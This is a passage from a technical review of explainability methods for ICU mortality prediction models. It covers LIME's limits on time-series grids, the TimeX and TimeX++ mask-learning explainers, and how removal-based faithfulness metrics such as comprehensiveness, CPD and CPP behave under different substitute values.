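LIME was designed for words and image patches, which usually carry some meaning on their own, but a single hourly value of one ICU variable often does not. If data preparation copied a lactate result forward from hour 12 through hour 20, replacing only the value at hour 15 leaves eight identical values, and the prediction may barely change. All nine values could then get scores near zero even though the predictor depends heavily on that result.

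*On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) notes that LIME relies on the output changing noticeably when relevant inputs change, which in a long time series requires altering groups of neighbouring points. The simplest grouping cuts the series into equal, non-overlapping windows. The paper also uses a method that places the boundaries to minimise squared error within segments, so that a segment can follow a stable stretch of the signal.

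No grouping suits every series. *TS-MULE* (2021), which adapts LIME to forecasting models, notes that image patches usually correspond to recognisable objects, whereas time series are hard to divide without domain knowledge. For ICU data, it would be sensible to start a new laboratory segment whenever a new result arrives, since values copied between results add no information about the patient's blood. Another option is to change what the parts describe. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reports that users commonly build features from the local context, such as moving averages, trends or differences. These could capture a rising lactate, but they no longer correspond to individual cells of the input.

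The user must also decide what to put in place of a removed segment. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) lists three options from earlier work: a random segment from the dataset, the segment's mean, or values from a generative model. The choice changes what the attribution measures. Replacing six hours of falling blood pressure with their mean removes the fall but keeps the low level, so the attribution measures only the effect of the trend. A segment from another patient replaces both. Captum, the library whose DeepLIFT code came up earlier, uses zero by default, according to its *Lime* documentation page, and zero is the population average after standardisation.

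The grouping also limits LIME's resolution. With twelve-hour windows, LIME gives one score to all the lactate values from hour 1 to hour 12. This puts it at a disadvantage in a test that removes individual cells, because all twelve cells have the same rank.

### What 200 samples can determine

By default, Captum treats each number in the input as a separate part, although its documentation recommends grouping inputs into a few parts. On the mortality grid, the default gives 1,537 unknowns (1,536 attributions and one intercept). Fan and colleagues ran LIME with 200 samples per patient in their clinical benchmark, which used different MIMIC-IV inputs. On the mortality grid, that many samples would give 200 equations for the 1,537 unknowns.

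| Parts | Unknowns, with intercept | Equations from 200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 1,537 | 200 |
| Six-hour windows | 229 | 200 |
| Twelve-hour windows | 117 | 200 |
| Whole variables | 33 | 200 |

(The window counts treat each of the four unchanging variables, such as age, as one part.)

With single cells as features, infinitely many sets of attributions reproduce all 200 predictions exactly, and these sets differ in at least 1,337 independent directions, so the penalty determines which set LIME returns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating an explanation's faithfulness from its fit to the samples, but here a perfect fit is possible whatever the predictor outputs. To check faithfulness, a user would have to test the linear model on altered records not used to fit it.

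The penalty's effect is easiest to calculate for a linear predictor. Suppose 100 cells have equal effects, the other 1,436 have none, and the samples have equal weights. With a ridge penalty close to zero, the fit uses the smallest coefficients that match the samples. On average, the coefficient of each important cell is 200/1,536, or 13%, of its true effect. Chance overlaps between the columns of zeros and ones add errors with a standard deviation of about 9% of that effect, so about 90 irrelevant cells would score higher than the average important one. If only one cell mattered, the errors would be about 0.9% of its effect, and it would stand out clearly.

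Lasso can give non-zero scores to at most 200 cells in this setting, so at least 1,336 are tied at zero. This is reasonable if the predictor uses very few cells. According to standard theory for Lasso with random inputs, it can reliably find the right cells only if there are at most roughly a dozen, again assuming an exactly linear predictor. A GRU that accumulates evidence over two days probably uses more than that. The result of a test that removes the top 10% of cells, or 154, could then depend on how the software breaks ties.

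Default settings can make this much worse. The Captum documentation lists defaults of 25 samples and a Lasso penalty of 1.0, though these may differ between releases. Captum uses scikit-learn's Lasso, in which a penalty of 1.0 leaves every coefficient at zero unless some column of zeros and ones has a covariance above 1.0 with the output. The covariance between such a column and a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so with these defaults LIME would give every cell of every patient an attribution of zero.

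The kernel does not rescue the method. If the software keeps each of 1,536 cells with probability one half, the number of removed cells is nearly always between 700 and 840. No sample is close to the patient's real record, and all are at about the same distance from it. Captum's default kernel, which uses cosine distance and a width of 1.0, gives them all weights of roughly 0.9. The "local" model then describes the predictor's behaviour on records in which half the data are missing, and these are out-of-distribution inputs. (The sampling in the original LIME paper varies the number of kept parts as well, so a few samples do stay close to the record.)

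A narrow kernel causes the opposite problem. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) analyse LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, with a squared distance equal to the number of removed parts. Removing one part reduces a sample's weight to $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth. With 20 parts, a typical sample lacks half of them and has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The squared errors then contribute almost nothing to the objective, so the penalty dominates and the attributions shrink towards zero. Tan and colleagues trace LIME's instability between random seeds to this effect. With 1,536 cells, a typical sample's weight would be $e^{-12{,}288}$, which a computer rounds to zero.

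They also prove that weighting uniform samples with this kernel has the same effect as keeping each part with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\kappa^2})$ and weighting all samples equally, if the penalty is rescaled to match. Their method, GLIME, can sample with this probability directly, which avoids running the model on records that would get almost no weight. At a width of 0.25, however, only about one sample in 5,800 would remove any of the 1,536 cells, so a user would still have to choose a wider kernel.

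Using more perturbed samples per explanation would help, but it would take longer. Fan and colleagues estimate that LIME would need 64 hours to explain all 137,778 samples in their mortality task, or about 1.7 seconds each. If time grows in proportion to the number of perturbed samples, raising that number from 200 to 1,537, the minimum for as many equations as unknowns, would increase the total to about 490 hours. Using twelve-hour windows would take less time, since 200 perturbed samples then exceed the number of unknowns.

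### TimeX: one network for all patients

*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) introduced TimeX. TimeX divides the predictor into an encoder $G$, which turns a record into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an output layer, which turns the embedding into a prediction. In the simplest GRU mortality model, the embedding is the final hidden state, a list of 200 numbers.

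TimeX trains three networks. A generator $H$ chooses which cells to keep. A second encoder $G^E$ starts with the same weights as $G$ and continues training on the masked records. A new output layer predicts from the second encoder's embedding. The second encoder and the new output layer form the substitute for the predictor.

The generator is a transformer, a type of network that can relate any hour to any other. It takes a record $x$ and returns a grid $p$ that gives each cell $(t,d)$ a keep-probability $p_{t,d}$ between 0 and 1. During training, TimeX draws a mask in which cell $(t,d)$ is 1 (kept) with probability $p_{t,d}$ and 0 otherwise. After training, the keep-probabilities are the attributions.

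The mask has to be discrete, with each cell either kept or replaced. Queen and colleagues argue that a continuous mask, which multiplies cells by fractions, can preserve a pattern while ranking its cells wrongly. Suppose a predictor responds to the hour with the highest lactate, and the two highest values are 8 at hour 12 and 3 at hour 20. A mask of 0.5 at hour 12 and 0.9 at hour 20 changes these values to 4 and 2.7. Hour 12 still has the highest value, so the prediction can stay the same even though the mask ranks hour 20 as more important.

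A discrete mask is hard to train because a step from 0 to 1 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. TimeX therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the discrete mask in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Training can then adjust the generator's weights based on errors in the substitute's output.

For a transformer predictor, TimeX can make the model ignore masked time steps by setting their attention to zero. A GRU has no attention, so TimeX replaces the values directly:

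$$x^m = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot b, \qquad b_{t,d} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{t,d}, \sigma^2_{t,d})$$

Each replaced cell gets a random draw from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of that variable at that hour across the dataset. A single draw is usually a plausible value for the cell, but the draws are independent, so a patient's masked temperature can jump from low to high and back within three hours, and even age can change every hour.

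Explaining a new patient takes one pass through the generator, without running the predictor or its substitute. For a dataset of human movement recordings with 10,200 cells each, Queen and colleagues report 580 seconds of training and then about one second to explain 534 recordings. If a hospital updates its mortality model, the generator will keep producing the same attributions until someone retrains it.

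### The four losses of TimeX

The training objective has two terms that make the substitute behave like the predictor and two that shape the mask. The predictor embeds patient $i$ as $z_i = G(x_i)$ and predicts $\hat{y}_i$. The substitute embeds the patient's masked record as $z^E_i = G^E(x^m_i)$ and predicts $\hat{y}^E_i$.

Model behaviour consistency compares the distances between patients in the two sets of embeddings:

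$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MBC}} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i,j} \left( D(z_i, z_j) - D(z^E_i, z^E_j) \right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients in a training batch, and $D$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. If two patients have a similarity of 0.9 in the predictor and their masked records have one of 0.4 in the substitute, the pair adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the sum. Queen and colleagues chose to match similarities rather than require $z^E_i$ to equal $z_i$ because the best representation of a masked record may differ from that of a full one.

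Label consistency applies the same idea to the predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}} = \sum_{i,j} \left( D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat{y}_i \,\|\, \hat{y}_j) - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat{y}^E_i \,\|\, \hat{y}^E_j) \right)^2$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are the same. When the predictor gives two patients very different risks, the substitute should too.

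As published, this formula compares differences between patients but not the two models' predictions for the same patient. Suppose the predictor gives two patients risks of death of 0.70 and 0.10, and the substitute gives them 0.30 and 0.90. The substitute has swapped the probabilities of death and survival for both, yet the divergence between the patients is unchanged and the loss is zero. A complete swap may be unlikely in practice, since the substitute's encoder starts from the predictor's weights. But a low label-consistency loss does not prove that the substitute makes the same predictions, so a user should compare them directly.

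The sparsity loss compares each keep-probability with a target $r$ that the user chooses:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = \sum_{t,d} \left[ p_{t,d} \log \frac{p_{t,d}}{r} + (1 - p_{t,d}) \log \frac{1 - p_{t,d}}{1 - r} \right]$$

Each term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when $p_{t,d} = r$. With $r = 0.1$, the term is 2.30 for a cell that the generator always keeps and 0.11 for one that it always replaces, so the generator will keep a cell only if this improves the other losses considerably. Queen and colleagues use $r = 0.5$ in most of their experiments. The term is then 0.69 in both cases and smallest when $p_{t,d} = 0.5$. This setting therefore pulls every cell's probability towards 0.5 rather than favouring small explanations, and the consistency losses have to move the important cells away from that value.

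The fourth loss favours connected explanations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} = \frac{1}{TD} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \left| p_{t,d} - p_{t-1,d} \right|$$

(The paper writes the absolute value as the square root of a square.) The penalty applies only to changes in the keep-probability from one hour to the next. A run of kept hours in the middle of the stay incurs the same penalty whether it lasts one hour or twelve, because the probability rises once and falls once. Three separate kept hours incur three times that penalty. This suits laboratory values copied forward over several hours, but it can also spread a high score from one decisive reading to its neighbours, which makes the exact hour harder to identify.

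The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MBC}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{LC}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}} + \lambda_E \left( \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda_{\mathrm{con}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} \right)$$

and the user sets the three weights $\lambda$. As printed, the sparsity loss is a sum over all cells while the connectedness loss is an average, so the balance between them changes with the size of the grid unless the software averages both.

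TimeX also learns "landmarks", which are typical points among the substitute's embeddings. Users can group patients with similar explanations by using these landmarks. Training blocks the landmarks' gradients from reaching the rest of the model, so the landmarks do not affect the attributions.

Unlike LIME's coefficients, the attributions from TimeX are unsigned. A lactate value that raised the predicted risk and an oxygen reading that lowered it can both have a keep-probability of 0.9, because the substitute needs both to reproduce the prediction. The keep-probability is how often the generator would keep the cell, given the chosen target and weights, and not the cell's share of the predicted risk.

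### Why the original predictor never receives a masked record

Queen and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the predictor on masked records instead of feeding a masked record to the original predictor and checking whether the prediction stays the same. The original was trained only on complete records, so a masked record with hundreds of random values is an out-of-distribution input, and the model can behave unpredictably on it. If the prediction changed, nobody could tell whether the mask had removed something important or the random values had caused the change. Fine-tuning makes masked records normal inputs for the copy.

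Because the copy is a different model, it may rely on different variables from the original predictor. Suppose the original relies on lactate and ignores blood pressure, although the two are correlated in the data. During fine-tuning, the copy could learn to estimate the risk from blood pressure when lactate is masked. The generator could then keep blood pressure, the copy could match the original predictions fairly well, and TimeX would highlight a variable that the original never used. Matching the embeddings as well as the predictions makes this harder but does not rule it out, because the embeddings of correlated variables also tend to be similar.

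TimeX also needs much more access to the original model than LIME. It copies the architecture and weights of the model's encoder and uses its embeddings. A hospital can provide these if it trained its own GRU, but probably not if it bought a risk score from a vendor.

### TimeX++: generated records and the original predictor

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, presented at the ICML conference, make two objections to TimeX: it needs the inside of the predictor, and a retrained copy can behave consistently without giving the right explanation. They start from the information bottleneck, a principle for choosing a short summary of some data that still predicts an outcome. For a masked record $X' = M \odot X$ and a label $Y$, the original principle is to maximise

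$$I(Y; X') - \alpha\, I(X; X')$$

Mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards an explanation that determines the label, the second penalises one that retains too much of the record, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

Liu and colleagues replace both terms. The original first term rewards masks that signal the label, for example by keeping a high value for one outcome and a low value for the other, wherever they occur in the record. The original second term can favour the wrong cells. Suppose a record contains many coin flips followed by their sum plus a little noise, and the label depends only on whether this last value is large. The last cell is the best explanation, but it holds a continuous number, which in theory contains infinitely many digits of information, so the second term favours keeping all the coin flips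 instead.

In place of the second term, they propose to penalise the number of kept cells and the entropy of the mask, which is highest when a cell's keep-probability is 0.5. This should push the keep-probabilities towards 0 or 1. They then rewrite the penalty as the same sparsity loss as in TimeX, but the derivation reverses the sign of the entropy. At their setting of $r = 0.5$, the sparsity loss for one cell is

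$$\log 2 - H(p_{t,d})$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Minimising this loss makes the entropy as large as possible, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The loss still has a sound interpretation as an upper limit on how much information the mask carries about the record. But in practice the generator has the same preference for undecided cells as in TimeX, and any firm decisions have to come from the other losses.

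The larger change is in how TimeX++ tests a mask. It first fills the masked cells with random values, as TimeX does, to obtain a reference record $\tilde{x}^r$. A second network, the conditioner $\Psi$, then takes the mask and the original record and produces a new record $\tilde{x} = \Psi(M, x)$, which should resemble real data. The new record goes to the original predictor, whose weights stay fixed. The total loss is

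$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}} + \alpha \left(\mathcal{L}_m + \lambda_{\mathrm{con}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}\right) + \beta \left( \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{dr} \right)$$

with three new or altered parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{JS}}\left(F(x) \,\|\, F(\tilde{x})\right) \right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{X}} \,\|\, \mathbb{P}_{\tilde{\mathcal{X}}}\right) \right]$$

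$$\mathcal{L}_{dr} = \frac{1}{T \times D} \sum_{t,d} \left( \tilde{x}_{t,d} - \tilde{x}^r_{t,d} \right)^2$$

Label consistency now compares the original predictor's outputs for the real and the generated record of the same patient, so a substitute can no longer swap death and survival. The second loss measures how far the distribution of generated records is from the distribution of real ones. The third keeps the generated record close to the reference record.

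As a side effect, the third loss pushes the conditioner towards filling gaps with averages. The conditioner does not receive the random values as input, so it cannot reproduce them. It minimises its expected squared error by outputting the true value in each kept cell and the average in each replaced cell, which is close to zero in standardised ICU data. The second loss pushes it towards more realistic variation, and $\beta$ cannot adjust the balance between the two losses because it multiplies both.

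Tests on synthetic data suggest that the generated records are more realistic by most measures. On a dataset with rising and falling patterns in one variable, Liu and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the real data of 0.06 for the generated records, 0.32 for filling with averages and 0.50 for filling with random values. By maximum mean discrepancy, however, the random values were closer to the real data on the same dataset, at 0.009 against 0.078 for the generated records. Neither measure shows whether a generated record is realistic for the particular patient.

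The conditioner also receives the full original record, including the cells that the mask removes. It could copy a removed lactate value into the generated record, or encode it in another cell, and the prediction would stay the same even though the mask had removed lactate. The third loss discourages this only weakly. On the mortality grid, restoring one removed value that is one standard deviation from average adds 1/1,536 to that loss. To rule this out, a user could check whether the predictions also stay the same with a conditioner that receives only the kept cells.

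TimeX++ updates its generator and conditioner by gradient descent on a loss that contains $F(\tilde{x})$, so the software must pass derivatives back through the predictor. Liu and colleagues describe the predictor as a black box, since TimeX++ neither copies it nor reads its embeddings. However, a vendor's system that returns only a risk score would not be enough without some way of estimating those derivatives. Of the three methods, only LIME works from outputs alone.

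TimeX++ also complicates the division between gradient-based and surrogate explainers. It trains a mask generator using the original predictor's gradients and takes the attributions from that generator, with no second predictor that imitates the first. As with TimeX, but unlike with integrated gradients, the attributions for a patient come from a trained network whose weights depend on a dataset and on chosen settings.

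### Counterfactuals in the 2026 version

In August 2026, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, extended TimeX++ to counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to predict a different outcome. The attribution method is essentially that of 2024. The new part learns a grid of changes $E$ and adds it to the record only where the mask allows:

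$$\tilde{x}_{cf} = x + M \odot E$$

During training, the method adds a noise term based on a real example from the target class, and an extra loss penalises changes outside the mask. Once the noise is gone, the formula prevents changes outside the mask. The method restricts changes this way because an unrestricted search can flip a prediction with tiny changes scattered across the record, which exploit weaknesses in the predictor and mean nothing to a reader. On heart recordings, the method reached the target class in 85% of cases with masks that covered about 8% of the cells.

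For an ICU patient with a high predicted risk, a counterfactual could show that lower lactate from hour 12 would have changed the prediction to survival. This gives the direction of the effect, which an unsigned keep-probability does not. Like an attribution, a counterfactual should not be used to guide treatment.

Zheng and colleagues also present the counterfactual as a causal check on the attribution, since it shows that changing the highlighted cells changes the prediction. Their default settings weaken this argument. The algorithm runs one mode at a time and trains with a sparsity target of 0.1 in counterfactual mode and 0.5 in attribution mode, so the two masks for the same patient can differ. A successful counterfactual therefore confirms only that changing the cells in its own mask can change the prediction.

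## How are faithfulness and preservation measured?

The usual way to check an attribution is to alter the patient's record and run the predictor again. A removal test replaces the values in the cells with the highest attributions and measures how much the prediction changes. The change should be large if the predictor relied on those cells. A preservation test instead replaces the values in the cells with low attributions, which should barely change the prediction.

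Nobody knows the true attributions for an ICU patient, but a removal test needs neither these nor the recorded outcome, because it compares the predictor's output before and after removing inputs. It works for any explainer, since it uses only the ranking of the inputs. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes it as the most popular way to estimate faithfulness.

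The score needs a baseline, because replacing 154 random cells (10% of the mortality grid) will usually change the prediction too. Fan and colleagues therefore scored a random ranking alongside the explainers. An explainer that does no better than the random ranking has not identified what the predictor uses.

### Measures that remove all the cells at once

Four common measures replace all the selected cells in a single step. Let $\hat{y}$ be the outcome to which the predictor gave the higher probability for the original record, $x_K^{\uparrow}$ the record with the $K$ highest-ranked cells replaced, and $x_K^{\mathrm{keep}}$ the record in which only those $K$ cells keep their values.

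Retained accuracy is the share of patients for whom the predictor still assigns the higher probability to the same outcome after the removal. Lower values are better. The measure is coarse for ICU mortality, because a patient's predicted risk can rise from 0.05 to 0.45 without counting as a change.

Cross-entropy reflects such shifts. A common version is $-\log F_{\hat{y}}(x_K^{\uparrow})$, averaged over patients, and higher is better. When the probability of survival for the same patient falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the cross-entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.60.

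Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the fall in the predicted probability directly:

$$\mathrm{Comp} = F_{\hat{y}}(x) - F_{\hat{y}}(x_K^{\uparrow}), \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = F_{\hat{y}}(x) - F_{\hat{y}}(x_K^{\mathrm{keep}})$$

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction needed the selected cells. Low sufficiency means that the selected cells were enough to reproduce it.

Jang and colleagues define sufficiency by keeping only the selected cells, as in the formula, whereas Fan and colleagues define it as the fall in probability after removing the features the explainer marks as irrelevant. The two definitions agree if "irrelevant" means everything outside the top $K$. But if it means only the lowest-ranked 10%, the test replaces 154 cells instead of 1,382, and almost any explainer will look better. Sufficiency scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if both tests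 replaced the same share of the record.

Sufficiency can also be negative, which makes "lower is better" misleading. With 20% removal on MIMIC-III, Jang and colleagues report a sufficiency of −0.084 for Extrmask, an explainer that learns a mask and replacement values. On average, the predictor became 8.4 percentage points more confident when it received only the selected cells. An explanation that preserved the prediction exactly would score zero, which counts as worse than −0.084 under this convention.

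Fan and colleagues combine comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one score, $\mathrm{Comp} \times (1 - \mathrm{Suff})$. This works as intended when comprehensiveness is positive, but when it is negative, worse sufficiency improves the score. For example, if comprehensiveness is −0.01, worsening sufficiency from 0 to 0.5 raises the score from −0.010 to −0.005.

The choice of $K$ is arbitrary, so some researchers repeat the test at several values. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) plots comprehensiveness against the share of the record removed and reports the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The AOPC summarises the fall in probability across the shares tested.

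### How opposite contributions cancel

These measures share a weakness when some cells raise the prediction and others lower it. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of four cells. With substitute values in all four, the predicted risk of death is 0.40. Lactate adds 0.30, oxygen saturation subtracts 0.25, blood pressure adds 0.10 and heart rate adds 0.08, so the prediction for the patient is 0.63.

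The two cells with the largest effects are lactate and oxygen saturation. Removing them together lowers the prediction by only 0.05, to 0.58, because their effects nearly cancel. Removing blood pressure and heart rate, the two weakest cells, lowers it by 0.18, to 0.45. An explainer that ranked the weakest cells first would therefore get the higher comprehensiveness score. Removing those cells also changes the predicted outcome from death to survival, so the same explainer would score better on retained accuracy as well.

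Jang and colleagues call this a sign-aligning bias. An explainer can score well by selecting cells that all push the prediction in one direction, even if each has a small effect. They argue that this bias has steered time series research towards methods that align signs, and propose measuring the effect of each removal separately.

### Cumulative prediction difference and preservation

Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) removes the cells one after another, starting with the largest absolute attribution, and adds up the size of every change:

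$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert p_k - p_{k-1} \rVert_1$$

Here $p_k$ is the list of predicted probabilities for all outcomes after $k$ removals, $p_0$ is the list for the intact record, and the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute changes from one list to the next. With two outcomes, a rise of 0.01 in the risk of death is also a fall of 0.01 in the probability of survival, so it contributes 0.02 to the sum.

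Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) starts from the other end of the ranking. If $q_k$ is the list of probabilities after removal of the $k$ cells with the smallest absolute attributions, then

$$\mathrm{CPP}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert q_k - q_{k-1} \rVert_1$$

A good explainer has a high CPD and a low CPP. In the four-cell example, removing lactate changes the prediction from 0.63 to 0.33, and then removing oxygen saturation changes it to 0.58. These changes total 0.55, or 1.10 when summed over both outcomes. For the wrong ranking, the changes are 0.10 and 0.08, which total 0.18, or 0.36 over both outcomes.

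The table compares the two rankings on every measure, with $K = 2$. The wrong ranking is blood pressure, heart rate, lactate, oxygen saturation. The last column shows a ranking by signed contribution, which puts lactate and blood pressure first and oxygen saturation last.

| Measure | By absolute size (correct) | Weakest first (wrong) | By signed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk after removing the top two | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
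| Same outcome predicted ("no" is better) | Yes | No | No |
| Cross-entropy (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.80 | 1.47 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| CPD (higher is better) | 1.10 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| CPP (lower is better) | 0.36 | 1.10 | 0.66 |

The wrong ranking scores better than the correct one on all four simultaneous measures and worse on both cumulative ones. CPP adds no information here, because in an additive model the CPD of the top half and the CPP of the bottom half always add up to the same total, here 1.46. In a recurrent network the cells interact, so CPD and CPP can favor different rankings.

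In an additive model, CPD at a single $K$ depends only on which cells are in the top $K$, not on their order. Jang and colleagues recommend computing CPD and CPP at several values of $K$ to assess the whole ranking.

### The same attributions with and without their signs

Jang and colleagues tested the bias on the MIMIC-III mortality task by ranking the same integrated gradients attributions in two ways. The unsigned ranking ordered cells by absolute value. The signed ranking put the cells that most supported the predicted outcome first, as in the last column of the table.

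| Ranking of the integrated gradients | Retained accuracy, 10% removed (lower is better) | CPD, $K = 50$ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |

Keeping the signs raised the share of changed predictions from 2.6% to 14.5%. It also moved integrated gradients ahead of Extrmask, which had the lowest retained accuracy of the other methods, 0.930. The attributions were the same, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the order of removal. CPD moved in the opposite direction, as in the four-cell example.

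The experiment shows that retained accuracy can't fairly compare a signed ranking with an unsigned one, but it doesn't show that the signed ranking is worse. A doctor may well want to know which readings led the model to predict death, and the signed ranking is the right one for that. Jang and colleagues themselves say that users typically want to find the cells that support a prediction. CPD instead measures which cells move the prediction most, in either direction.

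### Objections to the cumulative measures

CPD and CPP first appeared in the same paper as TIMING, a gradient-based explainer that scores best on CPD in that paper's main results. Researchers who design both a method and its test can unintentionally favour the method. Jang and colleagues also tried twelve settings of TIMING on MIMIC-III, with zero as the substitute value, and the default setting had the highest CPD. The twelve scores range from 0.345 to 0.366, while integrated gradients scores 0.342, so the choice of setting could account for much of TIMING's small lead.

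The TIMING paper defends its formulas on the grounds that they rank inputs only by the absolute values of their attributions, and so treat signed and unsigned explainers alike. It also reports the older measures, on which other methods lead. Integrated gradients does nearly as well as TIMING on CPD, which also supports the measure, because integrated gradients was published eight years earlier and could not have been tuned to it.

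With an all-zero reference input, integrated gradients assign no importance to a cell that already holds zero. The main version of the CPD test replaces removed cells with zero, so removing such a cell leaves the input unchanged. If data preparation filled missing values with zero, those cells come first in the CPP order for integrated gradients and add nothing to the score, whether or not the predictor used the fact that a value was missing. Mask-based explainers such as TimeX do not automatically assign zero importance to cells that hold zero.

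Jang and colleagues concede that alternating signs can inflate CPD, which happens because a predicted probability flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose the prediction is 0.50 and six cells each shift the log-odds of death by 2, three upwards and three downwards. If upward and downward cells are removed alternately, starting with an upward one, the risk moves back and forth between 0.50 and 0.12. Each removal changes it by 0.38, and CPD is 4.57. If the three upward cells are removed first, the risk falls to 0.12, 0.02 and 0.002, then returns through the same values to 0.50 as the downward cells are removed. Only the first and last removals change the risk by 0.38, and the other four change it much less, so CPD is 1.99. The two scores differ even though all six cells are equally important and every order is equally correct.

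The paper's rule is that methods should not use the signs of their attributions to arrange the order. This prevents deliberate manipulation, but two explainers that rank by absolute value can still differ in how often the signs happen to alternate. Computing CPD on the log-odds instead of the probability would remove this effect in the example, since every removal would then count as 2.

The most serious objection to CPD is that it adds up every change in the prediction, whether or not the change reflects a loss of useful information. A score of 0.342 over 50 removals means that each removal changed the predicted risk by only 0.0034 on average. If the prediction instead moved up and down by 0.01 at every step because the altered records were unfamiliar, and ended where it began, CPD would be 1.0. CPD can therefore improve because of fluctuations that Šimić and colleagues regard as a possible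 sign of an unsuitable substitute value or an inaccurate ranking.

The TIMING paper does not answer this objection directly, but CPP partly addresses it. If the predictor reacts to any alteration, removing low-ranked cells should also change its output substantially, and the explainer will have a poor CPP. The check is weaker when the low-ranked cells already hold the substitute value, because removing them does not create an unfamiliar record. Computing CPD for a random ranking that excludes such cells would show how much of the explainer's CPD comes from the disturbance alone.

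### What replaces a removed cell

Such fluctuations are one form of a problem with every removal test. A network cannot process an empty cell, so the tester must fill it with some value. As with the masked records in TimeX, the prediction may then change because the input is out of distribution rather than because information was lost.

*Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) discusses ROAR, a remedy from image research that removes the highest-ranked inputs from the training data as well and trains a new model, so that altered inputs are familiar to it. But the new model, like the fine-tuned copy in TimeX, may rely on different inputs from the original, so the result reflects how much redundant information the dataset contains more than how faithful the explanation is to the original model.

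Turbé and colleagues instead train the predictor with random alterations from the start and use the same kind of alteration in the test, so they use one model throughout. They measure how the prediction changes as they alter more of the highest-ranked values, then combine this with the result for the lowest-ranked values in a harmonic mean, which is high only if both results are good. Šimić and colleagues object that this method doesn't help someone who has to choose an explainer for an existing model, as a hospital auditor usually does.

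The alternative is to choose substitute values more carefully. Yeo and colleagues use MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to compare deleting a measurement, replacing it with the variable's median in the training data, and replacing it with the patient's closest observed value in time for the same variable. Deletion is possible because the records in their study are lists of measurements, but it doesn't work for a GRU that requires a full grid. They use the closest observed value for their main results because it best approximates a realistic alternative for that patient.

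However, the tester has to choose between keeping the record plausible and removing the information being tested. Suppose a patient's lactate stays at 6 throughout the stay and the average patient's is 2. Replacing the value at hour 12 with the nearest observed one changes nothing, so lactate will appear unimportant even if its high level determined the prediction. Replacing it with the population average, which is zero after rescaling, does test the effect of the level, but it creates an implausible record in which lactate drops from 6 to 2 and returns to 6 within two hours.

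The choice of replacement value considerably affects scores on the mortality task. At 10% removal, Jang and colleagues report a CPD of 0.549 for integrated gradients when they replace cells with zero and 0.243 when they use an average. This average appears to be the patient's own mean over the stay, since the population average would be about zero after rescaling. If so, removing age or gender has no effect when the average is used, because those values never change during the stay.

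The ranking of the explainers also changes with the substituted value. ContraLSP, the mask-based method of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, scores below TimeX++ when removed values are replaced with zero (0.051 against 0.074) and above it when they are replaced with the average (0.048 against 0.017). TIMING's lead over integrated gradients shrinks from 0.048 with zero to 0.007 with the average, and the smaller lead is less than the standard error of either score. The gap between integrated gradients and TimeX++ is large in both tests.

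### A comparison of 23 substitutes

Šimić and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of substitute values for time series. They tested 23 substitutes with 12 explainers on five datasets and five kinds of network, including an LSTM. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained several models and analysed five. Each dataset contains a single variable, such as engine sensor data or a fetal heart recording, so the results may not carry over to ICU grids.

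One test replaces short stretches of the series, step by step, until half of it has changed. It does this twice, once starting with the most relevant stretches and once with the least relevant. The second run can reveal that the replacement values themselves are driving the change in prediction. In one example, the predicted probability fell from 1 to 0 almost immediately in both runs, so the drop was not evidence of a good explanation.

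To compare the two runs, let $M_i$ be the predicted probability after $i$ steps from the most relevant end and $L_i$ the probability after $i$ steps from the least relevant end. The decaying degradation score is

$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (L_i - M_i) \left( \frac{n - i + 1}{n} \right)^3$$

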